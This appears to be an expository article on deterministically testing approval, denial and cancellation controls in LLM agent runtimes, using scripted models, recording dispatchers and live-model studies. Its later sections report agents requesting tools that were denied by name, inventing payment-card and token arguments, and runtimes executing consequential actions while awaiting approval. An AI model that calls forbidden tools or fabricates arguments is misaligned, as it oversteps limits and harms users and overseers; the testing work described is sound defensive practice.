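# Deterministic testing of safety controls in LLM agent runtimes

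## Agent runtimes, their stop controls and what makes a test deterministic

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop and uses its text to call tools, such as functions that read a database, send an e-mail or move money. The agent runtime is the ordinary software around the model. It runs the loop, stores the conversation state, checks permissions and executes the tool calls. Some authors, including Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), call it the harness. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, their paper, reports that the harness of OpenClaw, a popular agent, has over 196,000 lines of code.

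The runtime also provides stop controls, which let an operator hold back an agent's actions. It can pause a tool call until a person approves it, deny the call, cancel a whole run, or let a call or an approval expire after a set time. Because these controls are code rather than tendencies of the model, a tester can check them like any other code, by fixing the inputs, running the program and comparing the outcome with the expected one. A test is deterministic if it always gives the same verdict on the same code. Making agent tests deterministic takes some work because one of the inputs is the output of a model whose replies vary.

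### One turn of a refund agent

Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent has two tools: `look_up_order`, which only reads, and `issue_refund`, which sends money back to the customer's card. The shop requires a person to approve every refund. A customer writes that order 1182 arrived broken.

The model cannot look anything up or pay anything out itself. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. Here the first request names `look_up_order` and the number 1182. A short program in the paper by Xiong and colleagues shows how a runtime handles such a request. It calls the model, looks up each tool call in the reply by name in a registry, parses the arguments from text into values, runs the function and collects the results. The part that receives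 a call and runs the matching function is the tool dispatcher. One reply may contain several calls, which matters a good deal for approval.

That program runs every call as soon as it has parsed it. A runtime with stop controls checks each call before running it. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, documents a check that first looks for the tool on an allowed list, then looks at whether the call is trusted. If either condition holds, the call runs; otherwise, a person is asked. The order lookup runs because its tool is on the allowed list. The model then reads the order and requests a refund of 40 euros. This call meets neither condition, so the approval gate suspends it.

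In OpenAI's agent kit, a developer can mark a tool such as `cancel_order` as always needing approval, or supply a function that determines whether each call needs it from the call's parsed arguments and identifier. In one OpenAI example, the function holds any call whose subject line mentions a refund. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide, when a call needs approval, the run pauses, the application receives a list of interruptions, and the run later resumes from the same saved state. If a person approves the call, the dispatcher executes it and the model gets the result. If the person rejects it, the dispatcher should never receive the call.

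Cloudflare, which hosts agents, lists some approvals that typically pause a run for minutes, some that pause it for months or years, and some that pause it until a configured expiry. A runtime therefore often has to save the paused run to storage and rebuild it much later, perhaps on another machine.

### Safety and liveness

A tester might require that no refund goes out before approval and that an approved refund does go out. These are different kinds of requirement, and computer scientists have defined the difference precisely.

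Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that ends just repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property states that some bad thing never happens. Write σ for an execution and σᵢ for its first i states. P is a safety property if every execution outside P has gone wrong beyond repair at some finite point:

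σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

A liveness property states that some good thing eventually happens. P is a liveness property if no finite beginning α ever rules it out:

for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

"No refund before approval" is a safety property because once an unapproved refund goes out, no later event can make the execution acceptable. "Every approved refund eventually goes out" is a liveness property because the refund could still come, however long the customer has waited. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the gate's two requirements are a typical case.

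A runtime that reads the customer's message and then never acts satisfies every safety property that forbids an action. It sends no refund, so it never sends one too early, too often or after a rejection. Nearly all the properties people want from stop controls are of this kind. Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), a newsletter on software specification, makes the broader claim that a system that sits still satisfies all safety properties. But its safety properties also include deadlines ("respond within 100ms"), which an idle system misses.

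Tests can do less about liveness than about safety because they end after finitely many steps. RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties* state that finite traces are of no use for deciding a liveness property. *Safety, liveness, and fairness*, a chapter of the online textbook Practical Alloy, says that a monitor can detect a safety violation but would have to watch forever to detect a failure of liveness. In practice, a test can set a deadline instead. "The refund goes out within five seconds of approval" is a safety property by the newsletter's definition, a finite run can refute it, and the idle runtime fails it. A suite that only checks that refunds are withheld needs at least one such test, or it will pass a runtime in which refunds no longer work.

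### Four clauses for a stop

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, turns the everyday meaning of "stop" into four clauses. Khan derives them from the names of the controls, vendors' documentation and practitioners' guidance, and calls them an implied contract; no vendor has promised them as a specification. For example, an operator who requires the refund agent to get approval before a refund means that the refund does not happen until somebody approves it, however the runtime schedules its tasks.

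An effect, in Khan's vocabulary, is an action on the outside world, and a gated effect is one that the operator has put behind a stop. Reads such as the order lookup are not gated effects and may carry on during a pause. For an effect e, let C(e) be the set of times at which it executes. Let the run pause at time p, the decision come at time d, and the caller (the program or person that started the run) see a cancellation or timeout at time s. The clauses are then:

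- B1, approval: no gated effect of the run executes between the pause and the decision. No t in C(e) lies between p and d.
- B2, rejection: a rejected effect never executes. C(e) is empty.
- B3, resumption: each logical effect executes at most once. C(e) has at most one member.
- B4, cancellation and timeout: once the caller has seen the stop, nothing further from the run lands. No t in C(e) is later than s.

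B1 covers every gated effect of the run, including those in branches other than the one that triggered the pause, and it holds however long the person takes to decide. B2 and B3 both depend on what counts as the same effect, which the tester has to define before the test can count effects. If a resumed run repeats the request to refund order 1182, the runtime may give the request a new identifier, but the test has to count it as the same refund. A separate partial refund on that order is a different effect.

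All four clauses of the contract are safety properties, and Khan deliberately leaves out liveness. An empty C(e) for every e satisfies all four, so a runtime that does nothing conforms. None of the six real frameworks that Khan tested satisfied the whole contract.

Khan defines "executes" by the commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer take its action back by itself. For an e-mail this is the handover for delivery, and for a payment it is the request that captures the money. Computation before that moment and asking a gate for permission do not count as execution.

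Suppose `issue_refund` starts at second 0, sends the request that moves the money at second 2 and returns at second 5. If the caller sees a cancellation at second 1, the money moves after the cancellation and violates B4, but a tester who timed the refund by the function's start would miss the violation. If the caller sees the cancellation at second 3, the money has already moved and B4 holds. A tester who used the function's return time would report a false violation. Alpern and Schneider require that the bad thing a safety property rules out happen at an identifiable point, which here is the commit point at second 2. Each tool in Khan's test programs writes a single log entry at its commit point, so each violation predicate, a yes-or-no condition fixed before the run, has one answer per run.

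A substitute tool moves no money, so the tester decides where its commit point lies. If the substitute writes its log entry as soon as the call arrives, the test leaves out the two seconds of preparation during which a cancellation could still have come in time.

### Where the variation comes from

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, a preprint of August 2026, states that the same agent test can produce different answers and tool calls, so reproducing a failure requires controlling, replaying or at least logging whatever varied. Six things commonly vary.

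| Source | In the refund agent | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Model sampling | The model looks up the order first, or asks for the refund at once, or does both in one reply | Scripted model with a fixed list of replies |
| Time | An approval expires or a timeout fires by the machine's clock | Injected clock, which the test advances by hand |
| Scheduling | Two calls from one reply run in either order | Task runner with a set order, or checkpoints at which the test releases each task |
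| Network | The payment service answers late, twice or not at all | Recording dispatcher with prepared answers and errors |
| Random identifiers | Every run and every call gets a new ID | Counter, or a generator with a fixed seed |
| Storage order | Saved events or pending approvals come back in a different order | Fixture loaded into an empty store, with explicit ordering of reads and writes |

Model sampling draws the most attention. Its main setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) left the temperature at 1.0, the default at most providers, and made all ten of its simulated tools deterministic, so that any variation had to come from the model. A test of stop controls instead uses a script to fix the model's output and leaves the runtime as it is. Setting the temperature to 0 is not a substitute for a script.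 *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), a study of test code written by LLMs, used temperature 0 and still repeated each experiment three times to allow for leftover nondeterminism. Khan measured the frameworks without calling a model, reasoning that one would only add noise to a question about control flow.

An injected clock lets a test cover long waits without actually waiting. The test can move the clock forward a month in one line of code to check whether a month-old approval still works, provided that the runtime takes every time reading from that clock.

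Scheduling is harder to control, because the scripted model determines that two tool calls arrive in one reply but not which of them reaches its commit point first. The test can hold one tool back until the other has finished, and a second test can run the opposite order. Very small programs can be tested more thoroughly. Khan checked part of his own code with Loom, a tool that runs a program through every legal interleaving of its threads, which was feasible because only two threads competed for one lock. A full agent runtime has far too many interleavings for that, so its testers have to choose the orders that matter.

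Randomness in a test is harmless if the test can reproduce it. For one experiment, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows from fixed seeds, so anyone with the seeds can regenerate them. The order of writes to storage is a source of nondeterminism that is easier to overlook. Khan describes a crash injected at the same point on two machines. One machine then repeated a step and the other did not, because two writes had no fixed order.

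### Stubs, fakes and mocks

Programmers call these stand-ins test doubles and distinguish several kinds. A stub returns prepared answers, so every lookup of order 1182 returns the same broken teapot. A fake is a working but simplified implementation, such as an in-memory order database that lowers the refundable balance when a refund goes through. A mock is set up with the calls it should receive, and the test fails if they do not arrive as specified.

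Writers don't always follow these definitions strictly. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) quotes the strict definition of a mock, but its "mocked LLM" mostly returns prepared replies, which makes it a stub. One object can also be both a stub and a mock. In a code example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a stand-in for a search service returns a canned result, and the test then asserts that the service received exactly one call with the right query. By the definitions above, the scripted model is a stub. The recording dispatcher also returns prepared answers, but it keeps a log that the test inspects afterwards; some programmers call that a spy.

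The choice between a stub and a fake affects what a test can find. A stubbed payment service that always returns "refunded" will do so even when the same order is refunded twice, and only the log shows the duplicate. A fake with a balance would reject the second refund, which is closer to how a real shop works but may hide that the runtime sent it.

In a complete test of the refund agent, the fixture holds the customer's message, order 1182 and the rule that refunds need approval. The scripted model first requests the lookup and then the refund. The test runs the agent until it pauses and checks that the log contains one lookup and no refund. It rejects the refund, lets the run finish, advances the clock by an hour and checks the log again. A matching test approves the refund instead and requires exactly one refund within five seconds on the injected clock.

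Kohl and colleagues would base most of the testing on cases like this one, with a scripted model and the rest of the agent running for real, and would repeat the tests at every change. Others argue that a script contains only the replies its author thought of, so testers need to run live models many times and check properties that should hold across all the runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) finds foundations for this approach in older work on testing. Khan thinks the controls belong outside the framework, in a gate small enough for its logic to be proved.

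## The case for scripting the model and running everything else for real

Advocates of scripted testing say a test should replace only the model's choices and run the parser, permission policy, state store and tool dispatcher as in production. In *Mock the LLM, Keep the Tools Real*, Phoenix advises developers to stub as little of a system as they can, which for an agent is almost always the choice of tool call.

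Phoenix, a software developer, built a slideshow generator in which a person approves the idea, the proposed render and the finished render before publication. A full run against a live model took ninety seconds and cost money. Mocking the tools as well as the model would have made the tests fast, but they would have passed even with a broken page layout or input check. So he scripted the model's tool calls as a list and ran the real tools. He claims that the choice of tool call is an agent's only non-deterministic component. This overlooks clocks, schedulers and networks, but tests can replace those too while still running the real policy and parser.

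Engineers at the payments company Block test their agent in much the same way, according to Block's *Testing Pyramid for AI Agents*. Their tests of retries, turn limits, tool schemas and delegation to sub-agents mostly use a stand-in provider with canned replies. If one of these tests passes on one run and fails on the next, the engineers know the fault is in their software, not the model. The stand-in can also produce failures that are hard to get from a real provider on demand, such as an error partway through a run.

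A script can also include a forbidden request every time, so a test of a stop control reaches the denial code on the first run. Suppose a live model requests a forbidden refund in one run out of a hundred. The chance that n runs include at least one such request is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 runs and takes 299 runs to reach 95%. In most of those runs the denial code never executes, so the absence of refunds reflects the model's behavior and isn't evidence that the gate works. Better training makes forbidden requests rarer, so live runs test the gate even less often.

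### A denial test from start to finish

Suppose the shop suspends refunds by its agent. It replaces the rule that a person must approve each refund with one that denies every refund, and it still allows order lookups. The test below checks the new rule.

```
# fixture
message = "Order 1182 arrived broken. Please refund me."
policy  = { look_up_order: allow, issue_refund: deny }

# scripted model: one entry per reply
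model = ScriptedModel([
    call issue_refund(order=1182, amount=40),
    call issue_refund(order=1182, amount=40),     # retry
    call look_up_order(order=1182),
    text "I can't refund this order myself."
])

# stands in for the tools' real actions
dispatcher = RecordingDispatcher({
    look_up_order: "1182: teapot, 40 euros",
    issue_refund:  "refunded"
})

Runtime(model, policy, dispatcher).run(message)

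# assertions
assert dispatcher.log == [ look_up_order(order=1182) ]
assert model.requests[2] contains a denial of the first refund call
assert model.requests[3] contains a denial of the second refund call
assert model.requests[4] contains "1182: teapot, 40 euros"
assert number of model.requests == 4
```

The recording dispatcher runs after the policy check, so it logs only calls that the runtime has allowed. It has a prepared response for `issue_refund` so that if the policy wrongly allows a refund, the dispatcher logs the call instead of crashing the test.

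The first assertion checks that the log contains exactly one entry, the lookup. It fails if either refund ran or if the lookup didn't. An assertion that only checked for the absence of an `issue_refund` entry would also pass if the runtime did nothing, or if it paid the money through another tool, such as one that issues store credit.

The script includes the retry because runtimes keep state about earlier decisions. A runtime might mark a request as settled when it denies it, then skip the policy for any request with that mark. It would stop the first refund and pay the second. A fuller suite repeats the retry with a new call identifier and again with the amount changed to 39 euros, to check that the rule itself stops the refund, rather than a match with the earlier call.

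The next three assertions concern what the model received. If the runtime withholds the refund but returns an empty result, or a success, a real model may well tell the customer that the money is on its way. To check what the runtime returned, the test needs a scripted model that records the requests it receives. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, includes one called `fakeModel`, described in its *Unit testing* guide for JavaScript. It records the messages and options of every call, including calls where the tester has told it to throw an error.

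The test fixture has to fix the policy, just as the script fixes the model. bolinfest (2026), a contributor to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that several approval tests depended on rule files on the machine that ran them. If those rules allowed a broad range of commands, a harmless command such as `/bin/date` could bypass the approval step the tests were meant to exercise. He changed some of the tests to request a `touch` command that no local rule was likely to allow, and he named the reviewer explicitly in another fixture.

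Some libraries supply ready-made parts for tests like this. traitclaw, an agent library for Rust, includes a mock "dangerous" tool and a guard that denies every action. A test with that guard shows that the runtime enforces a denial, but not that the shop's own rule denies a refund, so the test above uses the real policy.

### Unknown tools, malformed arguments and a broken policy check

A permission check can also break down before it reaches a decision. The runtime fails closed if it then withholds the action, and fails open if it goes ahead. Three more cases, each a small change to the test above, test which one happens. Each case passes only if the log contains no refund.

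One test has the script request a tool that doesn't exist. A made-up name such as `refund_customer` should produce an error for the model and no log entry. Names that almost match a real tool are more revealing. If the policy compares names exactly but the dispatcher ignores case, a request for `Issue_Refund` matches no policy rule, but the dispatcher would match it to `issue_refund`. The refund then goes through unless the policy fails closed, which means denying any name for which it has no rule.

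Malformed arguments matter most when the policy depends on them. Suppose the shop allows refunds of up to 100 euros, and the script sets the amount to the text "400 euros" where the tool expects a number. A JavaScript check that denies the call if the amount is greater than 100 lets this one through, because "400 euros" doesn't convert to a number and the comparison is false. A refund tool that strips the word "euros" then pays out 400. The runtime prevents this if it validates the arguments before applying the policy and withholds the call when validation fails. The same test case should cover a missing order number and arguments that break off halfway.

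Awaken, another Rust framework, has published a smaller test of this kind. Its *Testing Strategy* guide shows a test that gives a greeting tool no name and expects an invalid-arguments error. The test calls the tool directly, with no runtime or policy around it. This is a sensible unit test, but it doesn't cover what the runtime does with a malformed call before the call reaches the tool.

For the remaining case, the fixture installs a policy function that raises an error, or points the runtime at a policy service that doesn't respond. The test should catch an error handler around the check that writes the exception to a file and then continues to the dispatcher. Since the policy returns no decision on the lookup either, the correct log is empty. An idle runtime would also pass, so the tester needs a control that runs the same fixture with a working policy that allows refunds and asserts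 that exactly one refund reaches the dispatcher.

When the policy check fails, some runtimes end the run, and others return an error to the model and continue. Both fail closed, but the tester should choose one in advance because each needs different assertions about the model's requests.

### Why the error message is weaker evidence than the effect log

A published R package for LLM applications tests its permission hook, a function that the runtime calls before it runs a tool, partly by looking for the word "denied" in the result. In one test, the hook allows everything, and the tool returns its normal result. In another, the hook allows listed tools without asking but must ask about any others, and nobody is present to ask. The test requests `dangerous_tool`, which is not on the list, and checks that the result counts as an error and that its text contains "Tool execution denied". A third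 test requests a listed tool and expects its normal result.

The denial test never checks whether the dangerous tool ran, and the tool leaves no trace beyond returning "ok". A faulty runtime could run the tool, consult the hook afterwards, overwrite the result with the denial message, and still pass. With a real refund tool, the money would already have been refunded. The test would also fail on a correct runtime if a developer changed the denial wording to "not permitted".

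The fix would have been easy, because another test in the same file already uses a tool that sets a flag, `tool_called`, when it runs. The denial test needed the same flag and an assertion that it stayed false. The message check is still worth keeping, because a denial in this package is an ordinary error that a general handler catches, and without the text a tester could not tell it from a crash. The test also relies on R running non-interactively, as a comment in the code notes, so a developer who runs it from a console might see a different outcome.

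An effect log can be simple. The mock tool in echo_agent, a Rust library, has a counter that the test reads after the run. In an example from Flow AI's *Test agents without provider calls*, the tool handler appends its arguments and call identifier to a list, and the test compares that list with the expected one.

Testers can also check the stream of events that many runtimes emit. Awaken's guide shows how to collect a run's events and assert that the run begins and ends properly, that every step that starts also ends, and that a tool call's start event comes before its completion event. These are good tests of ordering. But the runtime writes the events itself, so if a bug makes it run a tool without emitting an event, the stream won't show the call. When the substitute tool records the call itself, the record doesn't depend on the runtime's events.

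### Where test utilities cut the runtime

Several frameworks now ship tools for scripted tests. These tools differ in which parts of the system they replace, although their makers generally describe them as replacing only the model. The parts replaced determine which stop controls are still tested.

The narrowest substitution is `ScriptedLlm` in adk_managed, a Rust module for running agents. It implements the same interface as a real model provider and omits only the network call. The session loop, the checkpoints and the mechanism that parks a pending tool call all run as usual. Tool calls without an identifier get a predictable one, built from the turn number and the position within the turn, so testers can compare whole event streams byte for byte. `ScriptedLlm` is a stub that discards each request it receives, so the source comments are right that it is not a mock. To check whether the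 denial reached the model, a tester has to inspect the session's events or wrap the stub in something that records the requests.

Flow AI, which makes an agent runtime, puts the script in an unusual place, the user's message. The tester switches the runtime to a scripted interpreter and writes the tool calls there as JSON. Tool handlers, action dispatchers and the functions that decide whether a call needs approval all run for real. To test a gated plan, the test waits for an event that signals a pending approval and answers it with "approve", "reject" or "revise". According to the documentation, the dispatcher runs only after "approve", which a tester can confirm by using a dispatcher that keeps a log. Because the script takes up the user's message, the message can't also contain the customer's complaint about order 1182, and a control that inspects incoming messages would receive JSON instead.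 The test probably also leaves out the code that translates a real provider's reply into tool calls.

Temporal makes software that saves the progress of long-running programs so they can survive a crash. Its integration for LangChain's Deep Agents runs each model call as a separate saved step and lets sub-agents inherit the parent's model, so one substitution covers the whole tree of agents. The test helper replaces the model inside the saved step, so the test still covers the saving. A second helper, `MockTool`, replaces a tool with one that returns a fixed value. A tester who uses both helpers replaces the model and the tools but still runs the real runtime between them.

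Phoenix would object in general to replacing a real tool with a stand-in, but a stand-in is right for a denial test. With a real refund tool, any failure of the gate during testing would pay out real money. Phoenix's own method also allows tools to be skipped. Any step in his list may carry a prepared output, which his test code uses instead of running the tool and checks against the tool's declared output format, if it has one. He does this for tools that are slow, expensive or have outside effects, and tests each of them separately.

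His fake replaces more than his slogan suggests. His application calls a single client function, and the fake replaces that whole function, so it validates the arguments and runs the tools itself in a loop of a few lines. This does no harm in the slideshow generator, where people give their approvals between stages, outside the client. But in an agent whose permission check sits inside the client's tool loop, the same fake would remove the check along with the model. Every forbidden call in the script would run, and the tester would not learn whether production blocks those calls.

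A recording dispatcher can cause the same problem. In some runtimes the permission check is part of the dispatcher, so replacing the dispatcher also replaces the check. In those runtimes, the tester should keep the real dispatcher and register recording functions in place of the individual tools.

Pydantic's Python agent framework includes `TestModel`, a stand-in for the model that needs no script. By default, according to Pydantic's *Unit testing* guide, `TestModel` calls every tool the agent has and then returns a result. This allows a quick check of stop controls. If every consequential tool should be behind a gate, a run with `TestModel` should leave no consequential call in the log. However, `TestModel` makes up the arguments. In the guide's example, it always requests the weather for a past date, so the code for future forecasts never runs. Similarly, a rule that denies refunds above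 100 euros would go untested if the made-up amount were 100 euros or less.

For such cases, Pydantic has `FunctionModel`, which passes the conversation so far to a function the tester writes. That function can check for a denial and retry only if it finds one, as a persistent model might. The framework also has a global switch that blocks requests to real models, so a test whose stand-in model is missing fails immediately instead of silently calling a provider.

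### When the script and the run get out of step

A tester who scripts the model assumes they know how often the runtime will call it, and they can be wrong. LangChain built *DeterministicIntegrationChatModel* for one such case. During a long conversation, the agent calls the model mid-run for a summary. A model that works through a fixed list of replies returns the next one, say the refund call, and every later reply arrives one turn early. LangChain's model instead detects a summary request by its content.

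Temporal's `FakeModel` and other frameworks' fake models also differ in what they do when the script runs out, which affects the refund test in different ways. The Python edition of LangChain's *Unit testing* guide warns against sharing one fake model among several tests because the later tests fail once the replies are gone.

| Scripted model | Reply after the script has ended | Consequence for the denial test |
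|---|---|---|
| LangChain's `fakeModel`, JavaScript | Throws an error | The extra call shows up, unless the runtime swallows the error |
| LangChain's `GenericFakeChatModel`, Python | Fails because no reply is left | The same |
| adk_managed's `ScriptedLlm` | A placeholder text that marks the turn as complete | The run ends normally and the extra call goes unnoticed |
| Awaken's example | The text "Done." | The same |
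| Temporal's `FakeModel` | Starts again from the first reply | The refund request returns |

The model in the last row can cause false alarms. In the matching test of an approved refund, one extra model call would restart the script and produce a second refund request. If the approval rule lets it through, the log shows two refunds, even though the runtime only did what the stand-in model requested. The denial test's final assertion checks that the model received exactly four requests, so it catches extra calls with all of these models. `ScriptedLlm` counts requests for this purpose and keeps counting after the script ends.

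### Recorded sessions

A tester can also record the model's replies instead of writing them. In recording mode, a wrapper passes each request to a real model and saves the request and reply to a file. In replay mode, it looks up each request in that file and returns the saved reply. Block looks up replies by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the input messages, and its engineers record the external tool servers in the same way. Block's article is by someone who used to warn against record and playback in testing and now sees a use for it.

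A recording has details that a script's author would be unlikely to invent, such as odd formatting, unexpected combinations of calls and long conversations that would be tedious to write by hand. However, recordings are harder to maintain. For example, a recorded session with the refund agent might have three model calls, which produce a refund request, an order lookup and a closing text. The second and third requests to the model both contain the runtime's denial of the refund. If a developer changes the wording of that denial from "denied" to "not permitted", neither request matches its recorded fingerprint, and the recording can't be replayed past the first call. A scripted model that returns replies by position is unaffected.

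Even small changes can stop a recording from matching. The *Testing & Replay* guide for AgentLoom, a workflow tool, warns that a trailing space or a reordered tool result is enough to change the request's fingerprint. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a recorder that normalises tool-call identifiers before it compares requests, because OpenAI generates them at random and no replay would otherwise match. LangChain's *Integration testing* guide tells developers to delete the saved files and record again after they change prompts, add tools or expect a different sequence of calls.

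A replay that continues after finding no match can hide a fault, while one that stops with an error only takes up some of the developer's time. When AgentLoom finds no match, it returns a fixed reply, which is the text "Mock response" unless configured otherwise. In a denial test, that reply contains no refund request, so no refund reaches the dispatcher, and an assertion that forbids refunds passes even though the policy was never tested on one. AgentLoom reports whether each reply came from a match or from the default, so a denial test that uses it should assert that none came from the default.

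Recordings have a more basic limitation for testing stop controls, since they contain only what the model did when they were made. If the model never requested a forbidden refund, the replay won't include such a request. The recording in Docker's worked example is even less suitable for testing a gate, because the developer makes it with a flag that automatically approves all tool calls, so it contains no model replies to a denial. A tester can edit a forbidden call into the file, but that is already scripting the model.

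Developers also disagree about where to record. Docker and LangChain save the HTTP traffic between the agent and the provider. Understanding Data's *LLM VCR and Agent Trace Hierarchy* recommends recording one level higher, at the interaction with the model, arguing that ordinary HTTP mocking doesn't suit replies that vary and depend on context. Recording at the higher level spares the tester the details of each provider's format. But the code that turns a provider's reply into tool calls has to handle malformed arguments, and only a substitute at the HTTP level keeps that code in the test. For the fail-closed cases, this favours substituting hand-written replies at the HTTP level.

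### Scripted tests at BMW

The fullest account of the approach in industrial use comes from a January 2026 paper by Kohl and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services. They combine the mocked model with traces and automated assertions. A trace records what the agent did in one turn of the conversation. It consists of spans, one for each significant operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and each span records the operation's start time, end time and details. All the traces of a conversation share an attribute that links them. A small helper class searches the traces, so a developer can assert in one line that the agent called a certain tool with certain arguments.

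The main case study is a prototype assistant for drivers. In one published test, a customer gives a new phone number, and the assertions check that the agent looks up the customer and then updates the record with that number. In another, the customer wants winter tyres. The mocked model supplies the start of the conversation, including two tool calls that fetch the vehicle's status and the customer's data. The test then switches to the real model, which must find and book an appointment.

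Neither of these tests is fully deterministic. The phone-number test uses the real model throughout, and the tyre test uses it for the booking. Kohl and colleagues deliberately mix scripted and real model responses to steer a conversation to a certain point and see what the agent does next, which is useful for testing the agent's behaviour. A test of a stop control would need the opposite order, with the scripted model making the risky request at the end. Both published tests also check that the right tools ran, but neither checks that a forbidden tool did not run.

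The paper reports 96% test coverage for the driver assistant. Coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests, counted here in statements and branches, the alternative paths at each decision. The measured code has 136 statements and 20 branches in three files, which hold the agent's tools, definition and knowledge base. The tests missed one statement and only partly covered six branches. This is thorough for a small prototype, but it is weak evidence that stop controls were tested. A permission denial is typically one side of a branch, and a suite can reach 96% without running that side. None of the three files belongs to the toolkit that runs the agent. Coverage also can't reveal a check that nobody wrote, and the paper notes that structural tests fail to detect missing features.

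In a second case study, an agent helps engineers find the causes of cloud failures. The developers mock the tools to return signs of a known fault, then test whether the agent identifies it. They also check the order of the tool calls, because the agent should study the system's architecture before it reads the error logs. This kind of check also works for stop controls, where the decision has to come before the action.

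Kohl and colleagues say that their developers found faults faster and that the tests were quick to write and run. They acknowledge that this evaluation is qualitative and that measuring the benefit would take a large study comparing development with and without such tests. The cost-saving percentages they cite come from earlier work on test automation in conventional software, including a 2002 conference paper.

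## The case for testing with live models

Most scripted models return the same replies whatever they receive. If a developer rewrites the refund agent's instructions, or the provider updates the model, the agent may start requesting a refund for every complaint. The scripted tests will still pass because neither change affects the scripted replies.

In *Behavioral testing for AI agents*, which the software company Red Hat published in July 2026, Andrew Donheiser writes that tests with a mocked model "test your scaffolding, not your agent". His example is an agent that passes all its unit tests but runs a web search whenever a user types "Hello". He grants that mocked tests catch real bugs, such as faulty retries and parsing errors. But these tests don't run the model, which decides which tool to call.

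Donheiser's alternative is behavioral testing, which runs the agent with its real model and compares its behavior with fixed expectations. The tester writes a file of golden queries, each with the tools the agent should call and the words its answer should contain. For the refund agent, "Where is order 1182?" should lead only to a lookup, and "Hello" to no tool call. A small program sends each query to the agent eight times and counts the runs in which the agent calls the right tools. The test passes if the share of correct runs reaches a threshold such as 85%, which requires at least seven of the eight. Real model calls are slow and cost money, so in Red Hat's article these tests run nightly, while the mocked tests run on every code change.

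*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* gives a more general reason for repeating runs. Correctness for an agent is often "distributional rather than point-valued", since several answers may be acceptable and a single run shows only one. The paper therefore recommends assertions over many runs and over the whole trajectory, meaning the record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results.

It points to two older techniques that don't need a single right answer. In property-based testing, the tester states a condition that should hold for every input, such as "the agent looks up an order before it requests a refund on it", and a program generates inputs to look for a counterexample. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect, or none, and compares the outcomes. For example, a customer who sends the same complaint in capital letters should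 get the same refund.

### Requests that a tester would not think to write

Live models make requests that the author of a scripted test may not have imagined. *EnvOS* (2026), an October preprint on auditing agents that use computers, reports an experiment in which the configuration automatically approved one tool, `Read`, and denied 25 others by name. Claude Sonnet 5 nevertheless requested tools other than `Read` 1,591 times, on 801 of its 1,267 steps. Most of these requests were for `ListAgents` or `ScheduleWakeup`. Others were for `navigate`, and one was for `Navigate`, a near-match that a policy and a dispatcher can treat differently. Claude Opus 5 made only six such requests and Claude Fable 5.1 only one, so a tester using either model would hardly have noticed the problem.

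Models also invent tool arguments. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) studied conversations from which a benchmark had removed information that a tool required. The right response is to ask the user for it. GPT-5.4 asked at some point in 44% of these conversations and Gemini 3 Pro in 85%. In one of the paper's examples, the agent instead filled the gap with the placeholder `my_token`; in another, where a tool was missing, it supplied `card123` as a payment card. The benchmark provided what was missing on the next turn, and the agent recovered. The grader passed both runs because it checks the state of the system after each turn, not the kind of action the agent chose, and skips turns whose reference solution is empty. An assertion over the trajectory would have failed both runs.

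### How often a risky call comes with company

Khan measured how often live models make a consequential call in the same turn as a harmless one. This pattern matters because some runtimes pause one call for approval and execute the others meanwhile.

The researcher wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two read-only tools. Five tasks had a single goal, and five had the form "look up X and then do Y". The prompts never named a tool or suggested doing things at the same time. Each model attempted each task 100 times at temperature 1.0. A run ended at the first turn that contained a call to the consequential tool, and the test program never executed that call.

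All five models first ran through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. GPT-4o produced the pattern in 14% of runs where it called the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama almost never did.

Caution could have explained those near-zero rates in the three models. Khan tested this by removing the consequential tool from one task, which left two harmless lookups. GPT-4o still requested both in one turn in 12 of 15 trials. The other three models did so in none of their 90 trials, even though caution was unnecessary. He then accessed each of the three model families by another route.

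| Model | Route | Share of runs with the pattern | Highest share on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenRouter | 14% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenRouter | 4% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenRouter | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 2% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | OpenRouter | under 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | OpenRouter | under 1% | 2% |
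| Llama 3.3 70B | Together | 8% | 90% |

The Llama rows are the most instructive because both use the same model. When run through Together, a hosting company, Llama produced the pattern in 57 of the 63 runs in which it called the consequential tool on a task that involved a cleanup. A tester who had used only OpenRouter would have called it one of the safest models in the study. The comparison is weaker for Gemini and DeepSeek because the second route also used a newer model. Llama's 8% excludes 117 runs in which it made up tool names that Khan could not classify, such as `create_replenishment_order`.

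The rates also depend heavily on the task, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o did worst on the cleanup task, while Claude did worst on a transfer task where GPT-4o never produced the pattern. A rate measured with one model is therefore weak evidence of the rate for its successor.

### Live models on a real runtime

A request does no damage until a runtime executes it. Khan connected four live models to LangGraph, a widely used agent runtime, and tested them on three tasks that had produced the pattern in the earlier study. Each model ran each task 100 times, as before. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the consequential action executed while the run was waiting for approval. This happened 133 times with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and never with DeepSeek.

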